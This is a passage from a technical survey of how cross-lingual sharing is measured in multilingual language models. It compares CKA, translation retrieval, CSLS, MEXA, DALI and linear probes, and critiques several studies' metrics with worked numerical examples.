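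An earlier paper, *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (Del and Fishel, 2021), tested combinations of similarity metric and sentence representation. It found that the languages appeared to diverge only when PWCCA was used with the CLS token.

The CLS token is a poor choice in the early layers. In the first five, CLS vectors had cosine similarities close to 1 for both parallel and random sentence pairs. The CLS vector hardly depends on the sentence in these layers, so high similarity between languages is not evidence of shared meaning, and a decline in later layers doesn't show that the languages are separating. BERT's training uses the CLS vector only at the last layer, to predict whether one sentence follows another in the corpus, so it doesn't particularly encourage the vector to summarise the sentence earlier. Even in later layers, mean pooling matched sentences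 with their translations more accurately, by about 0.3 accuracy points.

This is a good argument for mean pooling over CLS pooling in multilingual BERT, but a weaker one for CKA over PWCCA. Evidence independent of both indices, from sentence matching and studies of the model's behaviour, settled the disagreement, and in this case it supported CKA. In the Normformer case, the same kind of evidence supported PWCCA. So neither index is generally more trustworthy, and where they disagree, sentence matching is an easy way to find out which is wrong.

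### CKA as a replacement for cosine

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as the default for comparing representations because they consider it immune to the effect of text length on mean-pooled cosine. Switching from cosine to CKA on CodeLlama-7B reduced the share of variance in Python proximity explained by their three predictors (mainly length) from 72% to 13%. The coefficient for length changed from 0.86 to −0.37. For English–French and English–German sentences in Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA. They also report an average CKA of 0.9997 for each language pair and conclude that the languages have converged almost completely.

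Most cross-lingual studies compute CKA as described above, with one row per sentence and a single score for the whole dataset. Mitra and Kumar instead compute a separate score for every pair of sentences, with one row per token. Tokens don't match one-to-one between languages, so they use only tokens that occur in both sentences, such as names, numbers and punctuation marks, and require at least three.

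With three rows and 4,096 coordinates, the formula for random noise gives about 0.999. Real token vectors are not random noise and may have a much lower effective dimension, but with three rows the average score over all reorderings is at least 0.5 for any vectors, because *γ* is at least 1 and *n* − 1 is 2. Their synthetic test, which shows that CKA doesn't vary with length for random vectors, has the same problem. The shorter text in each pair has 100 tokens, so CKA compares at most 100 rows. With so few rows and 4,096 coordinates, unrelated random vectors score about 0.98 or higher, which leaves the score almost no room to vary with length or anything else.

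Using only shared tokens also brings back the problem of identical tokens. The model described earlier, which gives each token a fixed vector and encodes no meaning, would produce identical matrices *X* and *Y* for every sentence pair, so CKA would be exactly 1.

Then there is the formula. Mitra and Kumar add up the squared entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* and divide by the sizes of *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y*, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This equals the earlier definition if *X* and *Y* are already centered, but they don't mention centering. Without it, the common mean of the hidden states dominates both tables. If the tokens' hidden states have length 1 and pairwise inner products near 0.86, at the lower end of what Holmström and colleagues measured, each table has ones on the diagonal and values near 0.86 everywhere else. Any two sets of tokens would then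 score close to 1.

Mitra and Kumar's description of the metric's invariances doesn't settle whether they centered. They claim that CKA ignores all invertible linear maps, which is true of canonical correlation analysis but not of CKA. They also claim that this covers a shift along the common mean, but a shift is not a linear map. Later they say that CKA is not translation-invariant and call this appropriate because the common mean is the translation they want to ignore. But a metric that ignores a translation is by definition invariant to it. CKA has this invariance when properly centered, but not as written in their formula.

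Mitra and Kumar report results for CKA and the RV coefficient as separate metrics, although linear CKA and the RV coefficient are the same thing according to Murphy and colleagues. For CodeLlama-7B, the coefficient for length is +0.51 with one and −0.37 with the other. The two calculations must have differed, perhaps in centering or in which tokens they included, and the sign of the main result depends on that difference.

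The value of 0.9997 is therefore compatible with either nearly complete sharing between English and French or none. Scores for unrelated sentence pairs with the same number of shared tokens would help distinguish these cases, but Mitra and Kumar report none. Such scores might also explain why CodeLlama-7B scores 0.65 on code while the larger CodeLlama-13B scores 0.997. The two models belong to the same family, so this difference is hard to attribute to how well each relates Java to Python.

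Sentence length can also affect ordinary CKA, which has one row per sentence. Suppose each row is an average over tokens that includes a massive activation at the first token. The activation adds the same long vector to every row, divided by the number of tokens. Centering removes the average of this contribution but not its variation, which follows 1/*m* for an English sentence with *m* tokens and 1/*n* for a French one with *n*. If this direction dominates, CKA is close to the squared correlation between 1/*m* and 1/*n*. Long sentences have long translations, so the correlation might be 0.9, and CKA would be about 0.81 even in a model that shares no meaning between the languages. Debiasing would not help, because the lengths of sentences and their translations really are correlated.

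Mitra and Kumar's criticism of raw mean-pooled cosine doesn't depend on any of this, but the case for replacing it with CKA remains open. Their claim that convergence is real but the special role of English is an artefact of the metric also remains open. CKA is symmetric between the two languages and discards position before comparing them, so it can't show whether French hidden states lie close to the output vectors of English words. It would give the same score whether the model worked in English, French or neither.

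## Translation retrieval

Unlike CKA, translation retrieval compares English vectors with French ones directly, by turning the comparison into a search. The researcher takes *N* parallel sentences, computes one vector per sentence at some layer, and ranks all *N* French vectors by their similarity to a given English vector. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the vectors of sentence *i* in the two languages, retrieval accuracy is the share of searches in which the translation comes first:

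$$\mathrm{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(x_i,y_i)>\max_{j\neq i}\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i,y_j)\Big]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. That condition is the semantic hub inequality, except that the translation has to be closer to the query than every other French sentence in the pool, not just one. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 1/*N*, or about 0.1% for the 1,012 FLORES sentences.

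Searching from French to English can give a different accuracy than searching from English to French, because a French sentence can be the nearest neighbour of an English one without the reverse being true. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, therefore computes both directions and states which one it reports.

### What ranking removes and what it leaves

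Ranking removes any distortion that raises all candidates' scores equally, as the common mean did in the earlier example. Retrieval accuracy can therefore be compared between a model whose random pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 and one with an average of 0.99. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, chose retrieval over cosine similarity for a similar reason. They argue that the exact distance between a sentence and its translation matters less than whether the translation ranks first.

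Distortions that favour some candidates over others can still affect retrieval. A rogue dimension that varies from sentence to sentence can reorder the whole list of candidates. Length can do the same, because mean pooling usually gives longer candidates an advantage in every search.

Accuracy also depends on pool size. Suppose that every translation scores three standard deviations above the average wrong candidate, and that the wrong candidates' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. A single wrong candidate then outscores the translation with probability 0.00135. The translation comes first in 87% of searches with 100 candidates, 26% with 1,012 and almost none with 10,000. With a lead of four standard deviations, these figures rise to 99.7%, 97% and 73%. Pool size doesn't affect how well the vectors are aligned, so an accuracy reported without *N* is close to uninterpretable.

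The effect is easy to find even though real scores are not independent. It probably explains much of the 11-point drop in accuracy that Zhou, Salhan and colleagues saw when they added the training sentences to their pool.

The difficulty of retrieval depends on the candidates' content as much as on their number. The translation of a sentence about photosynthesis is easy to find among sentences from football reports, but harder to find among sentences from a biology textbook, because the wrong candidates score higher. Two studies that each use a pool of 1,000 sentences can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

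### French pools and mixed pools

The languages in the pool can matter most. Suppose the English sentence vectors have length 1 and each pair has a cosine of 0.4. Each French vector is its English counterpart plus an offset of length 3, which is the same for all French sentences and at right angles to all the English vectors. The French vectors then have length √10, and the similarities are as follows.

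| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| English sentence and its French translation | 1/√10 = 0.316 |
| English sentence and a wrong French sentence | 0.4/√10 = 0.126 |
| Two different English sentences | 0.4 |
| Two different French sentences | (0.4 + 9)/10 = 0.94 |

If the pool contains only French sentences, every search from English succeeds, because the correct translation scores 0.316 and the other French sentences score 0.126. If we add all the English sentences except the query, every search fails even though the vectors haven't changed, because each unrelated English sentence scores 0.4, more than the translation.

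In LAReQA's terms, the French pool tests for weak alignment and the mixed pool for strong alignment. Results on the mixed pool can also depend on the direction of search. In this example, English queries find their translations in the mixed pool if the offset is shorter than 2.29. French queries need an offset shorter than 1.01, because the offset makes French sentences resemble each other. With an offset of length 2, all searches from English succeed and all searches from French fail, so the mixed pool is worth searching in both directions.

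LAReQA shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of pool. Roy and colleagues further trained multilingual BERT to match questions with the sentences that answer them, using several versions of the training data. They tested the models on 1,190 questions in 11 languages. Their score, mean average precision, reaches 1 only if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

| Training data | Pool in the question's language | Pool in all 11 languages |
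|---|---|---|
| English questions and answers | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 11 languages, question and answer in the same language | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The same, with one language per training batch | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 11 languages, question and answer often in different languages | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the mixed pool has about 13,000 candidates and 11 correct answers per question. A model that ranked the same-language answer first and the other ten correct answers last would score only about 0.09 there. But the order of the models also changes between columns. The model in the second row is nearly the best at finding answers in the question's own language and the worst in the mixed pool.

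The model's training explains why. Each batch mixed languages, and the model learned to push a question away from the other answers in its batch, most of which were in a different language from the question. The correct answer was always in the same language. Training on the same data with one language per batch more than doubled the score in the mixed-language pool without lowering the score in the single-language pool.

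Roy and colleagues also removed one of the 11 correct answers from the mixed pool. The second-row model scored 0.15 when the removed answer was in the question's language and 0.23 when it was in another language chosen at random. For the model trained on mixed-language pairs, the difference was only 0.01.

A model can also show strong alignment for some language pairs but not others. When only one correct answer was left in the mixed pool, the model trained only on English scored 0.61 for English questions with German answers and 0.06 for Arabic questions with Chinese answers.

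A constant offset seems to explain part of these failures. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) applied several corrections to the models in the first two rows and found that centering worked well on LAReQA. In the constructed example, subtracting each language's mean would make every search in the mixed pool succeed. As with cosine similarity, though, the claim would then be about the vectors with the offset removed.

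A failure in a mixed pool therefore shows that being in the same language contributes more to similarity than having the same meaning, and shared function words such as "the" can add to this same-language similarity. It isn't evidence that the languages share nothing.

### Hubness and the CSLS correction

Even in a French-only pool, some candidates rank first for far too many English sentences. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) describes hubs, which are nearest neighbours of many other vectors, and anti-hubs, which are nearest neighbours of none. If a French hub ranks first for 30 English sentences, at least 29 of those searches fail, even if each English sentence is fairly close to its own translation.

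Researchers measure hubness by counting how often each candidate *y* appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of the queries. This count, *N*ₖ(*y*), averages *k* when there are as many queries as candidates. A few very large counts make the distribution highly skewed to the right. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) computes the skewness of *N*₁₀ for a model that searches for sentences in another language. The skewness was lower in all three languages tested when training included information about which words correspond.

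Hubness tends to increase with the number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds this whether hubness is measured by skewness or by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which puts them at risk of hubness, though the risk is probably smaller when most of their variance lies in a few directions.

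Conneau and colleagues' correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), penalises vectors that are close to many others. For an English vector *x* and a French vector *y*,

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r_F(x)-r_E(y)$$

where *r*_F(*x*) is the average cosine between *x* and its *K* nearest French vectors, and *r*_E(*y*) is the average cosine between *y* and its *K* nearest English vectors. *K* is often 10.

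Suppose an English sentence has a cosine of 0.60 with its translation and 0.65 with a hub. The translation's average cosine with its ten nearest English sentences is 0.45, and the hub's is 0.62. Without *r*_F(*x*), which is the same for all candidates in one search, the translation scores 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75 and the hub scores 1.30 − 0.62 = 0.68, so the translation now ranks first.

Hubness and anisotropy are different problems, though they are often cited together to explain why cosine similarity fails. *Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tries to separate their effects, using five commercial-grade embedding models and 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. It measures reciprocity, meaning whether an expression and its translation are each other's nearest neighbours. After controlling for the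 other predictors, hubness explained 30.2% of the remaining variance in reciprocity, and anisotropy explained 0.3%.

The first of these numbers is less informative than it looks, because hubness lowers reciprocity almost by definition. A hub that is the nearest neighbour of 30 expressions can be the *mutual* nearest neighbour of only one. The tiny effect of anisotropy is more informative, and we should expect it if anisotropy is mostly a common mean that raises every score without changing the order. The result comes from idioms in models built for search, so it may not apply to ordinary sentences in the hidden states of a language model.

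The study also reports that CSLS closed 63.5% of the gap between the worst and best reciprocity, 130 times the effect of deleting the hub vectors. It concludes that hubness is a fault of the similarity metric, not of particular vectors, and recommends CSLS as the default for multilingual search.

That advice is reasonable for someone building a search engine, but CSLS can hide an offset in a test of shared position. Suppose we apply it to the mixed pool in the constructed example, with *K* = 10. Each English distractor has an average cosine of 0.4 with its nearest English queries, while the French translation averages 0.145. If we again leave out the query's own term, the distractor scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the translation scores 0.632 − 0.145 = 0.487. Accuracy rises from zero to 100%, although the languages are as far apart as before. A researcher testing for strong alignment should also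 report the plain cosine result.

### Retrieval across layers and languages

Liu and Niehues used retrieval to compare the layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They mean-pooled the hidden states of 997 FLORES sentences in 35 languages and searched for translations in all 1,190 directions. They ranked candidates with a score related to CSLS, which divides the cosine between two sentences by their similarity to their neighbours, whereas CSLS subtracts that similarity.

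Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as the semantic hub hypothesis predicts. But the average over all directions stayed below 50%, and low-resource languages reached less than half that average. Liu and Niehues call this weak alignment overall, though one could as easily call it strong, since chance is 0.1%. Neither description shows how much of the accuracy comes from meaning.

They then trained the models on slot filling (labelling parts of a command, such as a date or a place), with an added objective that pulls translations together in a middle layer. Averaged over layers and language pairs, retrieval accuracy in Llama 3 was 73.2% with this objective and 39.4% without it. In Qwen 2.5 it was 20.5% with the objective and 20.9% without. Slot filling in languages without task data improved slightly in both models, so retrieval accuracy did not reliably show whether the extra training had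 helped. Retrieval accuracy is also weaker evidence of shared representations in a model trained this way, because the objective trains the model to do almost exactly what the test measures.

### MEXA

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, turned retrieval into a score for how well a mainly English model covers other languages. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cosine between sentence *i* in the other language and sentence *j* in English. The score at one layer is

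$$\mathrm{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[c_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},\,c_{ji}\}\Big]$$

MEXA counts a sentence only if it and its translation are each other's nearest neighbours, which is stricter than ordinary retrieval. With *n* sentence pairs, each pair must be more similar than 2*n* − 2 mismatched pairs, so chance is 1/(2*n* − 1). If the similarity of translations is three standard deviations above the average for mismatched pairs and *n* = 100, MEXA would be about 0.77, compared with 0.87 for retrieval in one direction. All the mismatched pairs are still between languages, so MEXA tests only for weak alignment.

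Kargaran and colleagues used the first 100 FLORES sentences, or 103 Bible verses for a much larger set of languages. They calculated that a random similarity matrix would match at least 5 of 100 pairs with a probability of only 0.00016. This is a good argument that higher scores are not due to luck, but matching is easier in a small pool, so a MEXA score of 0.8 from 100 sentences would probably be much lower with all 1,012.

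Across nine models, MEXA had an average correlation of 0.90 with the models' performance in different languages on reading comprehension, general knowledge and science questions. This makes it a useful predictor where no benchmark exists. The correlation doesn't show that alignment causes the performance, since more training text in a language could easily improve both.

Hubness can affect MEXA, although Kargaran and colleagues say that MEXA avoids it by not using absolute cosine values. Hubness is a property of rankings, so if a single English hub outscores the correct translation for 30 French sentences, MEXA loses at least 29 matches. Hubs are therefore unlikely to produce a high MEXA score, but they can produce a low one for a language that the model represents well.

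### DALI and its strict variant

MEXA gives one score for a whole language, but a developer may want to know whether a particular test question is well aligned. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) for multiple-choice tasks. In XStoryCloze, for example, each item is a short story with two possible endings. The researcher adds each ending to the story, in English and in Hindi, and takes the hidden state at the last token of each of the four texts. DALI is 1 for that item if each English version is more similar to the Hindi version with the same ending than to the Hindi version with the other ending.

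The pool here is tiny, so an item with two endings would pass a quarter of the time if the four similarities were random. Strict DALI makes the test harder by adding distractors from within each language. The matched English–Hindi pairs must also be more similar than the two English versions are to each other, and than the two Hindi versions are. Random similarities would meet all of these conditions about 8% of the time.

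At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi items passed DALI and 64.9% passed the strict version. Ravisankar and colleagues describe the difference as false positives that the strict version corrects, which seems too strong. The within-language distractors contain the same story in the same language, word for word up to the ending, so an item can fail against them even when its representations share a good deal of content across languages. In the offset example, the French vectors contain exactly the English content plus a constant, yet every item would pass DALI and fail the strict version.

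Ravisankar and colleagues give one example of a false positive, a story about a medical student. Swapping in English hidden states corrected the model's answer only near the last layer. We can't generalize from one story to the other 28% of items. It is safer to read the two scores as measurements of weak and strong alignment on the same data.

Both are at least related to the model's performance on the task. Ravisankar and colleagues compared alignment on questions the model answered correctly in both languages with alignment on those it answered correctly only in English. They measured it with DALI, strict DALI and a version of MEXA computed on the task's own texts. Alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 combinations of language, benchmark and metric, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

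### Surface cues and hard negatives

A retrieval accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence than a comparison with a chance level of 0.1% suggests. Chance, 1/*N*, is the accuracy of vectors that contain no information, and even coarse information can raise accuracy far above it. Suppose a model's vectors encode only a sentence's length band (one of 20) and topic (one of 10), and that translations always match on both. If 1,000 candidates are spread evenly over the 200 combinations, each search ends in a five-way tie. Picking one of the five at random succeeds 20% of the time, which is 200 times chance, even though the model can't distinguish between sentences in the same length band on the same topic.

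Names and numbers are even stronger cues. In a pool of ordinary news sentences, the earlier model that only matches identical tokens would nearly always find the translation of the sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes.

A hard negative is a wrong candidate written to defeat such cues, typically a near-copy of the translation with one fact changed. For example, "Marie Curie a refusé le prix Nobel en 1903 et 1911." replaces "received" with "refused". It has as many tokens as the correct translation and shares the same six with the English sentence, so the model that only matches tokens scores both at 0.52.

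To expose token matching, the near-copy must change a word that already differs between the languages. If it had changed 1911 to 1921 instead, it would share only five tokens with the English sentence and score 0.44. The model would then reject it because of the lower token overlap, even without any understanding of dates.

*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, by Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, introduces Cross-Lingual Semantic Discrimination, a task that measures how well an embedding model ranks the true translation above distractors with similar wording but a different meaning. A language model writes the distractors, so the test needs only parallel sentences, and they built datasets for German and French news. DALI is similar, because its wrong candidates repeat the whole story and change only the ending. The 92.9% for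 Hindi is therefore more impressive than the same accuracy against one random sentence.

A model can also rank a near-copy above the correct translation for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a sentence has 12 tokens with unrelated meanings, and mean pooling gives each the same weight. If the translation scores 0.60, a near-copy with one changed meaning scores 11/12 of that, or 0.55, while an unrelated sentence scores 0. The translation leads the near-copy by only 0.05, which a little noise can reverse. A simple control is to run the same search within English, with a paraphrase in place of the translation and an altered paraphrase as the near-copy. If the model fails there too, its sentence vectors are losing detail, and the original result is only weak evidence about sharing between languages.

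To measure how much accuracy depends on surface cues, researchers should add the near-copies to the ordinary pool rather than replace the pool with them. Chance accuracy is 20% with five candidates and 0.1% with 1,000, so the difference in accuracy between a small pool of near-copies and a large pool of random sentences doesn't isolate the effect of surface cues. If one near-copy per sentence is added to a pool of 1,000, all the original candidates remain, so any drop in accuracy comes from searches where a near-copy outranked a translation that had previously ranked first.

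## Cross-lingual probing

Cosine similarity, CKA and retrieval compare whole vectors, so the directions with the largest values usually decide the score. A probe can ignore those directions if they don't help. Most probes are linear. To predict whether a sentence is about sport, for example, a linear probe computes

$$\mathrm{score}(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

for a hidden state *h* and predicts "sport" if the score is positive. Training sets the direction *w*, and *b* determines where along that direction the threshold lies.

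### Transfer, joint and language probes

Researchers use three kinds of probe to study how languages share representations. They train a *transfer probe* on one language and test it on another. They train a *joint probe* on examples from all the languages and test it on new examples from each. A *language probe* predicts which language the input is in.

| Probe | What success implies | What failure implies |
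|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Both languages encode the property along a similar direction and at similar values | The directions differ, an offset moves the values, or one language doesn't encode the property linearly |
| Joint | One set of weights can read the property in every language, possibly from separate directions | If one-language probes work, the encodings conflict |
| Language | Some direction separates the languages | No linear boundary separates the languages in the dimensions tested |

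A joint probe can succeed even if the languages share no representation. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. English sentences about sport are at (1, 0) and other English sentences are at (−1, 0), while French sentences about sport are at (0, 1) and other French sentences are at (0, −1). A joint probe with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = 0 gives every sport sentence a score of 1 and every other sentence −1, so it is always right. A probe trained only on English would use *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 and give every French sentence a score of 0, which is no better than guessing. Hidden states with 4,096 coordinates can contain a separate sport direction for each of dozens of languages.

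A joint probe, trained on English and French, is more informative when compared with a probe trained on French alone. If the two languages have completely separate directions, the English examples contain no information about the French direction, so adding them shouldn't help. If they do help, the directions probably overlap.

A probe trained on one language can fail on another even when both languages encode the feature along the same direction. Suppose that English sentences have the value 1 along some coordinate if they are about sport and −1 otherwise, while French values are offset by 3, giving 4 and 2. The English probe has its threshold at 0, so it labels every French sentence "sport". If half of the French sentences are about sport, its accuracy is 50%. Subtracting each language's mean removes the offset and raises the accuracy to 100%.

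Only the part of an offset *a* that lies along *w* has this effect, because *w*·(*h* + *a*) = *w*·*h* + *w*·*a*. An offset at right angles to *w* doesn't change the scores, however long it is. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy is therefore useful, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random sport sentence scores higher than a random non-sport sentence. In the example, AUROC is 1 in French even without centering.

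A successful transfer probe shows that the languages share one usable direction, but each language may also have others of its own. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) split hidden states into many features and trained classifiers on them. Classifiers trained on English features scored about 0.89 to 0.90 out of 1 on Russian text, although the languages' top features overlapped little.

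### A comparison on speech models

*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) compared one-language, joint and transfer probes on the same recordings. The models it studied turn speech into vectors, so the numbers may not hold for text models.

Their main dataset consists of FLORES sentences read aloud in 40 languages. For each recording, they averaged the model's hidden states and trained a linear map from this average to the vector that a separate text model assigns to the English version of the sentence. The map succeeded on a test recording if its output was closer to the vector for the right English sentence than to the vector for any other sentence in a test set of 350, so chance accuracy was 0.3%. The test sentences and speakers did not appear in training. For the transfer probes, they trained on 39 languages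 and tested on the one left out.

In the model w2v-BERT-2.0, the one-language probes averaged 36% accuracy and the joint probe 47%. The joint probe did better in 36 of the 39 languages other than English, which is hard to explain if each language has its own directions. But good results within languages did not guarantee transfer. In the model XEUS, accuracy fell from 33% with one-language probes to 15% with transfer probes.

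In OmniASR-7B, the transfer probes, which were trained only on other languages, scored slightly higher than probes trained only on the test language (33% against 30%). But the transfer probes had roughly 39 times as much training data, so this doesn't show that examples from the test language are less useful than examples from other languages. Matching the number of training examples would make the comparison fairer.

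Krahn and Fosler-Lussier also subtracted each language's mean, as in the offset example. For w2v-BERT-2.0, this closed the gap between transfer and one-language probes, so the transfer failures came mostly from an offset. For XEUS, it had little effect, which suggests that the languages encode meaning along different directions. A version of OmniASR-7B trained further on transcription had the largest offsets. Its one-language probes reached 82% and its transfer probes 57%, and subtracting the means recovered most of the difference.

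### Probes that fail in their own language

A transfer score is meaningless if the probe doesn't work in the language it was trained on. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes on the text model XGLM-1.7B to distinguish sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from otherwise identical sentences with an agreement error. The study covered 17 languages, giving 272 combinations of training and test language. Transfer accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66.

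This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model shares more between similar languages. The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes scored between 0.375 and 0.497 on their own languages, where guessing gives 0.5, and these are four of the five most distant languages in the sample. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47. The bad probes may have caused the difference, but dropping the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

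Researchers can address this problem by reporting how well each probe does in the language it was trained on before reporting any transfer. They also need a probe trained in the test language. If a French-trained probe can't detect agreement errors in French either, an English-trained probe's failure to do so is not evidence for or against shared representations.

### Controls

The simplest control is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. Researchers have to compute it in the test language, because an offset can make a probe predict that class for every sentence. If 70% of the French sentences are about sport, a probe that labels every French sentence "sport" is 70% accurate, which looks like partial transfer. Averaging its accuracy on sport sentences (100%) and on other sentences (0%) gives 50%.

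A second risk is that the probe memorises its training examples. A linear classifier in *d* dimensions can fit any labels on up to *d* + 1 points, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. So with 4,096 coordinates and 1,012 FLORES sentences, it can fit even random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Only accuracy above that on the control task counts as evidence about the model.

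Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a similar control, counting a probe as successful only if it did significantly better than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 5 points. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average vectors for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In five models, they fitted probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. Compared with probes fitted on the test language, the success rate fell only marginally in the Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. They took all vectors from the last layer, where languages should separate under the semantic hub hypothesis, so the failures are only weak evidence against sharing in the middle layers.

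Parallel sentences make memorisation harder to notice. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 800 English sentences and tests it on their French translations. If the vectors of translations lie close together, a probe that had memorised a random label for each English sentence would return the same labels in French. High accuracy would then show only that the vectors can be used to match translations, which retrieval tests more directly. The researcher should therefore test the probe on French translations of English sentences left out of training.

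Testing a probe on new sentences may not be enough if they use the same words or sentence patterns as the training sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements. The probes were nearly perfect on simple affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The equivalent test for a sport probe is to train it on sentences about football and tennis, then test it on sentences about swimming and non-sport sentences on equally unfamiliar topics.

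Probes can also rely on surface features. A score such as "3–1" or the name of a footballer looks the same in English and French, so a classifier that sees only digits, names and sentence length may transfer quite well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place a probe's score *R* between a floor *F*, which simple features of the input already reach, and a ceiling *C*, which the full input allows:

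$$U=\frac{R-F}{C-F}$$

If the ceiling is 0.9, a probe score of 0.6 gives *U* = 0.63 with a floor of 0.1, but only 0.25 with a floor of 0.5. Garg applied a text-only floor to four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and the truth of statements. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained the others. In a cross-lingual test, the researcher should train the surface classifier in English and test it in French, as with the probe.

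Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tested whether the transfer probes relied on names, a surface feature, by replacing names in the English candidate sentences with phrases such as "the place". The probes for w2v-BERT-2.0 still found the right sentence 33% of the time, so names alone can't explain the probes' success. Accuracy for the weaker models fell to between 7% and 14%.

Some labels, such as sentence length, also change when a probing dataset is translated. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) therefore recomputed such labels after translating English datasets into French and Chinese.

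Finally, researchers can run the probe on a model that can't have learned the property. They usually choose a copy with random weights, and Garg cites earlier studies in which probes on random encoders reached high accuracy. An untrained multilingual model still gives a shared token the same input vector in both languages, so transfer that depends on shared tokens may survive. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier instead used a speech model trained only on English. Probes trained on one language with this model averaged 13% on the other languages, which is a much better baseline than the 0.3% from guessing. On Bible recordings with a single speaker per language, the same model averaged 48%, and none of the multilingual models beat it with joint or transfer probes.

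### Counting tokens that fit another language's cluster

Holmström and colleagues used language probes to find out why a measure of sharing gave strange results. They call it GMM dominance per token, or *λ*, and adapted it from Shani and Basirat (2025). GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. For each layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Pool 10,000 token vectors from each of ten languages.
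2. Find the principal components and keep the smallest number that hold 98% of the variance, but at least two.
3. Fit one cluster per language to what remains, using the mean and covariance of that language's tokens.
4. Count the tokens that another language's cluster fits better than their own.

If *P*(*t* | *z*ᵢ) is the probability that the fitted clusters assign to language *t* for the reduced vector *z*ᵢ, and *s*ᵢ is the token's actual language, then for *N* tokens

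$$\lambda=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{i:\;P(s_i\mid z_i)<\max_{t\neq s_i}P(t\mid z_i)\Big\}$$

If the languages occupy the same region, tokens should often fit another language's cluster best. If the reduced vectors contained no information about language, a token would fit its own language's cluster best about one time in ten, so *λ* would be about 0.9.

At their highest-scoring layers, Qwen3-8B has a *λ* of 0.90, SmolLM3-3B 0.89 and BLOOM-7.1B 0.79. XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B both have 0.03, which is odd because XGLM was trained on 30 languages and OPT almost entirely on English.

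The number of components differs just as sharply. Every model with a high *λ* had only two components left at its highest-scoring layer, whether its full vectors had 1,024 or 5,120 coordinates. Two is the minimum, so one component may have been enough to account for 98% of the variance.

Holmström and colleagues then trained language probes at every layer on the full vectors, on the components that *λ* keeps, and on the components it discards. With ten languages, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

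| Where | Full vector | Kept components | Discarded components |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 | at least 96% | about chance | 96–99% |
| All layers of XGLM and OPT | at least 96% | close to the full vector | low |

The first row describes most layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3, including layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3's 36. The vectors in those layers still contain information about language, but the calculation of *λ* removes it before the step that would detect it.

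### Sharing in Qwen3 and XGLM

Massive activations are a likely cause of the collapse to two components. Suppose one token in 25 has a value of 1,000 along some direction where all other tokens have 0, and the other directions combined have a variance of 1. The variance along that direction is 0.04 × 0.96 × 1,000², or 38,400, which is more than 99.99% of the total. The differences between French and English, or between one meaning and another, are in the remaining fraction of a percent. The ten clusters would then coincide because the kept components mostly separate a few unusual tokens from the rest in every language.

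Qwen3 may still share a great deal across languages, as its high *λ* suggests. A score computed from the full vectors, based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, is 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for OPT-6.7B. But *λ* would have been just as high if the discarded dimensions had kept the languages completely apart.

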